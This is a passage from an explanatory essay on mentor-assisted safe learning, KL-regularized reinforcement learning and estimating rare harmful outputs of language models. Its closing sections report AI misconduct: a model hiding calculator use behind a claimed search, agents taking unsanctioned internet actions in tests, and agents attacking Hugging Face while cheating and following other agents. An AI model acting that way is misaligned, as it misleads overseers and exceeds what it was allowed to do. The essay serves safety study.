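The agent gets all its information about safety from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that it needs some outside source, because it cannot tell on its own whether an action it has never taken will turn out wonderful or disastrous. The agent's own contribution is to learn to act without help, so that the share of rounds in which it needs the mentor tends to zero. Their impossibility result also shows that without a learnable class of policies, even a perfect mentor can't save an agent that asks too rarely.

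The guarantee is weak if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor's survival probability tends to zero, any agent satisfies the regret criterion in the long run. Plaut and colleagues answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application where no such mentor exists. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, they use a stricter criterion that compares the logarithms of the survival probabilities. If the mentor survives with probability 1% and the agent with 0.01%, the original regret is only 0.0099, but the difference in logarithms is 4.6.

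Local generalization is a more serious weakness than reliance on the mentor. Suppose a robot works near the edge of a cliff, and one action goes from harmless to certainly fatal over one centimetre. L is then 100 per metre, and the robot must have a stored answer from within a tenth of a millimetre to keep the risk of a mistake below 1%. In the extreme case, any deviation from the mentor's action is fatal, however similar the inputs. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks few questions cannot then guarantee that it will avoid every mistake, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

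Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the agent does not need to know L or the features that make two inputs similar. It needs only a measure of how unfamiliar an input is. The main alternative is Bayesian inference, where the agent assigns probabilities to possible worlds and asks for help when these leave it unsure whether an action is safe. This requires a prior that includes the true world, or a good approximation of it, and calculations that are often infeasible. Plaut and colleagues still think it is too early to abandon the Bayesian approach.

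### Environments that the agent changes

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, it must also earn reward. The environment is a Markov decision process, so the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. There can be infinitely many states, some of them impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent. Regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. The mentor's total is based on the states the mentor would have reached, not the ones the agent reached, so after an agent enters Hell, its regret grows in every round that the mentor would have spent in Heaven.

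The proof connects four learning problems:

1. It starts from an ordinary online learner that gets feedback every round.
2. It turns this into a learner that gets feedback only when it asks.
3. Adding questions in unfamiliar situations produces an agent that avoids catastrophe.
4. The last step shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without modification.

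The last step works because an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every environment covered by the assumptions must have other properties that also guarantee high reward. Avoiding catastrophe in a single environment would not be enough, since an agent can avoid catastrophe there and still earn little reward.

The resulting agent's regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than T. Earlier guarantees like this covered only finitely many states, where an agent with enough time can ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues argue that the finite-state assumption is unrealistic because an agent in the real world never sees exactly the same state twice. They also argue that assuming a mentor is practical where people already work alongside the system, as when a doctor oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver rides in an autonomous vehicle.

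The agent aims only to match the mentor, so a cautious but mediocre mentor leads to a mediocre agent. But Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent's reward approaches the optimum if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment. Under other strong assumptions, an agent with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, can do without a mentor.

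Low regret of this form limits the chance of an early catastrophe because it counts the lasting damage. The bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is about 31,600 for n = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring other factors. Suppose a catastrophe adds 0.8 to the regret in every later round and the agent never outperforms the mentor. A catastrophe in the first half of the run then adds at least 400,000, so its probability is at most about 8%. But a catastrophe in the last 1,000 rounds adds at most 800, so the same bound would allow one in every run.

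## What carries over to trained AI agents

The learners described so far keep an explicit weight for every action. Modern AI agents are neural networks, which don't store a separate number for each action. But two standard methods of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does, reduce to multiplicative weights if the agent is simple enough. The formulas are only a rough guide for real AI systems, and researchers have begun to measure rare outputs directly.

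Figures without a named source are short calculations from the formulas.

### Natural policy gradient

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. The simplest kind is a table with a number θ for each state s and action a. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b)), summed over all actions b

Policy gradient methods adjust θ in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. Natural policy gradient rescales this direction to account for how strongly each adjustment changes the probabilities. On a table, the update becomes

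new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(η × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this and calls the updates "identical to the classical multiplicative weights updates". It uses Q minus the state's average value as the payoff, which gives the same probabilities because the average cancels.

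*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) uses the same update for problems in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that, from a uniform start, every action has positive probability after any finite number of updates. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) shows that when several agents each use natural policy gradient on their own tables, each runs multiplicative weights, so the delays and cycles of multi-agent learning can affect them too.

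With one state and fixed rewards, the log-odds of the catastrophic action fall by ηΔ per update, as before. With several states, the gap Δ depends on what the agent would do later, so it changes as the agent learns. Suppose the catastrophic action gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the task, while the alternative leads to a second state with 100 actions. One of those actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

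If all actions in each state start with equal weight, the alternative is worth only 0.01 at first. At η = 0.1, the probability of the catastrophic action rises from 50% to about 89% over the first 50 updates. By then the agent has learned enough about the second state that the alternative is worth more than 0.6. The probability of the catastrophic action falls back to 50% after about 115 updates and then keeps falling.

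*Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) cites work connecting exponential weights with TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms. When these algorithms train neural networks, they adjust parameters that many situations share, so they follow the table update only approximately.

### A penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers often apply reinforcement learning to a language model that has already learned to imitate text. To keep it from changing too much, they can subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The policy then maximises

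expected reward − β × Σ π_i ln(π_i / ref_i)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. As with the entropy bonus, reward_i − β ln(π_i / ref_i) must be the same for every action at the maximum, which gives

π_i ∝ ref_i × exp(reward_i / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. The result is a single multiplicative-weights update with the reference model as the starting weights and a learning rate of 1/β. The entropy bonus is the special case where the reference is uniform. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula was already known in statistical physics and control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

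If the catastrophic action's reward is Δ lower than that of every alternative, then

log-odds = reference log-odds − Δ/β

Suppose the reference model takes the catastrophic action with probability 10⁻⁴, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1. The odds are multiplied by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000, which leaves a probability of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per decision. Over a billion decisions, the agent would make about 4.5 catastrophic choices on average. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is about 99%.

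| β | Reward gap | Probability per decision | Expected number in a billion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 674 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 674 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 738,000 |

With a gap of 1, β must be at most 0.062 to keep the expected number of catastrophic actions over a billion decisions below 0.01. For a trillion decisions it must be at most 0.043, so a thousandfold increase in decisions requires only a 30% cut in β. But a lower β also magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward mistakenly favours the catastrophic action by 0.2, that action's odds grow about sevenfold at β = 0.1 and about a hundredfold at β = 0.043.

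With a fixed reference, the log-odds stop falling at this level however long training continues. If the developer resets the reference to the current policy after each update, every update lowers the log-odds by another Δ/β. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that natural policy gradient is exactly this procedure, with β = 1/η. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the reference is the policy from a few training steps earlier.

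When a single decision has a random outcome, the formula uses the average reward. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that weighting each combination of action and outcome by exp(reward / β) instead makes the agent risk-seeking. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a gamble gives +1 or −1.2 with equal chance, an average of −0.1. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the gamble's odds by 0.37, whereas weighting the outcomes would multiply them by about 11,000 because the +1 outcome dominates the sum.

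### Nearly optimal policies

The formula describes the exact optimum, but training only approaches it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) restates a standard identity for how far a policy falls short on the penalised objective:

shortfall = β × KL divergence of the policy from the optimal policy

An error in a rare action's probability adds little to this shortfall. Suppose training gets everything else right but leaves the catastrophic action at its reference probability of 10⁻⁴, which is 22,000 times the optimal level. The KL divergence is then about 10⁻⁴ × (ln 22,000 − 1), or 0.0009, and the shortfall is 0.00009. Few developers would notice that difference on a reward scale where the gap is 1, but the error raises the expected number of catastrophic choices in a billion decisions from 4.5 to 100,000.

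Low regret has the same weakness. A developer who wants to know the remaining probability has to measure it separately.

### After training stops

A developer usually stops training a model before releasing it, or at least between versions. The catastrophic action's probability p then stops falling, so the cumulative risk grows with every use, as it does under a constant exploration floor. Over N decisions, the expected number of catastrophic choices is N × p. Starting from p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, a learner that kept updating, with the action's log-odds falling by 0.1 per round, would make only about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ expected catastrophic choices however long it ran, while a frozen policy would exceed that total after 11 decisions.

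*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message involved one decision with probability p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ of being catastrophic, there would be about 11 catastrophic choices a day, and the chance of at least one would reach 50% after about 88 minutes.

Freezing also changes how much practice a learner needs. With equal starting weights, ηΔ = 0.1 and a 1% tolerance for total future risk, a learner that keeps learning during use needs 70 rounds of harmless practice. If the developer instead freezes it after practice and uses it a billion times, it needs 254 rounds, plus 23 more for every further tenfold increase in use.

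The constant rate is an average over situations. A frozen model's choices still depend on its input, so its probability of a catastrophic choice can be far higher in some conversations than in others. The average changes if users start giving the same model different tasks.

### Where the model breaks

In a table, an update in one state changes only that state's probabilities. In a neural network, the same parameters produce behaviour in every situation, so training against one harmful answer can suppress similar answers that the model has never given. But this suppression may not carry over when the question is reworded. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a query, even without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

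Training also gives a model something close to bandit feedback. The model receives rewards only for the responses it generates, whereas the formula assumes a reward for every possible response. At a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, the catastrophic response would appear about once in 220 million samples. A run with a million samples would almost certainly contain none, so direct experience could not push the probability that low, and any further decline would have to come from generalisation.

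Gaps in the reward can matter more than its average accuracy. Suppose harmful responses have a combined reference probability of 10⁻⁴, and the reward penalises the responses that make up 99% of that probability but scores the remaining 1% as harmless. At β = 0.1, the combined probability of the penalised responses falls to 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. The missed responses stay at 10⁻⁶, about 220 times as high, or about 1,000 harmful responses in a billion.

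Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When sampling, many systems exclude tokens below some probability cut-off, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. This can eliminate a catastrophic response that depends on one very unlikely token. But a response of 20 tokens that each have a probability of 38% has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and an ordinary cut-off would allow every one of them. If the cut-off keeps 95% of the probability at each step, removing the other tokens makes this response about 2.8 times as likely.

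Another obstacle is that there are too many possible responses for any computer to store a weight for each. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of just ten tokens.

*AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (Hazan, 2023) considers debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Since any sentence is a legal move, Hazan puts the number of strategies at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many for multiplicative weights or any other method whose running time grows with the size of the game.

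Hazan and his co-authors replace the list of weights with queries to an AI system. If the system can give suitably randomised, approximately best replies to the strategies played so far, their algorithm can keep regret low in a time that depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies. For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, that logarithm is roughly 1,000. Asking only for the best reply is not enough, because a known lower bound shows that the running time would still be far too long. Hazan said in 2023 that the algorithm was not yet practical.

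### Measuring rare outputs

The formulas cannot reliably predict a trained model's rare outputs, so researchers estimate how often they occur from samples. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without wording meant to get around their safeguards. For each request, they compared one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

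| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such errors were much rarer, at least for that model. The models are also small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

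Sampling becomes impractical for much rarer outputs. Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws from an altered model that produces the harmful output more often, then weights each draw by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, and matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

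Yang and colleagues altered the model's parameters instead and tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Once they had trained the altered model, 128 samples per estimate kept 95% of errors within a factor of about 16 on average for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small. They chose events whose true probabilities they could check, and they used small models because those checks need many samples. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method works than evidence about catastrophic behaviour in deployed systems.

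Liu, Didier and colleagues pause a batch of partly written answers at several points, make extra copies of those in promising but rare groups and drop some of the common ones. This avoids building an altered model. They adjust each answer's statistical weight so that the final estimate is unbiased even if they guess poorly about which answers are promising, though a poor guess makes the estimate noisier.

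If the model always picks its most likely token, only the inputs are random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this case in models with up to four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The paper's new estimator often did best when over- and underestimates were penalised about equally. An older estimator that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily, as they would be for a catastrophe.

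A developer also needs to know how the risk varies across inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's probability p of producing a particular output. The chance that n queries produce it at least once is one minus the product of their (1 − p) values, the same kind of product that gives a learner's survival probability. A few queries with unusually high p often account for much of this risk, and a small test can miss them.

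Jones and colleagues forecast these high values from the ten highest in the test. They assume that −ln p, where p is the highest probability for any query, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The tests assumed the same mix of queries in deployment as in evaluation, so they did not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

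OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test with realistic inputs. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last answer and have a new model write a replacement. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 answers for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not significantly more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates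 changed by at least half.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is about 1,100 times the rate in the worked example. If a million sampled answers contained no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that rate would produce 7,500 failures daily.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, with internet access allowed and some safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* did not show that these agents followed multiplicative weights or any similar learning rule.

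Failures may also be correlated. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular context, other copies are likely to do the same. He cites OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because other agents were doing so. However, the agents that found a shared message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly they influenced one another.

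Catastrophic failures that occur in clusters are harder to detect than independent ones, even at the same average rate. Suppose copies of a model make a million decisions a day and average one catastrophic choice a day. If the failures are independent, a month of testing at that scale will almost certainly reveal some. If they come from a shared trigger that occurs on one day in 10,000 and causes 10,000 failures at once, the same month of testing has a 99.7% chance of revealing none.
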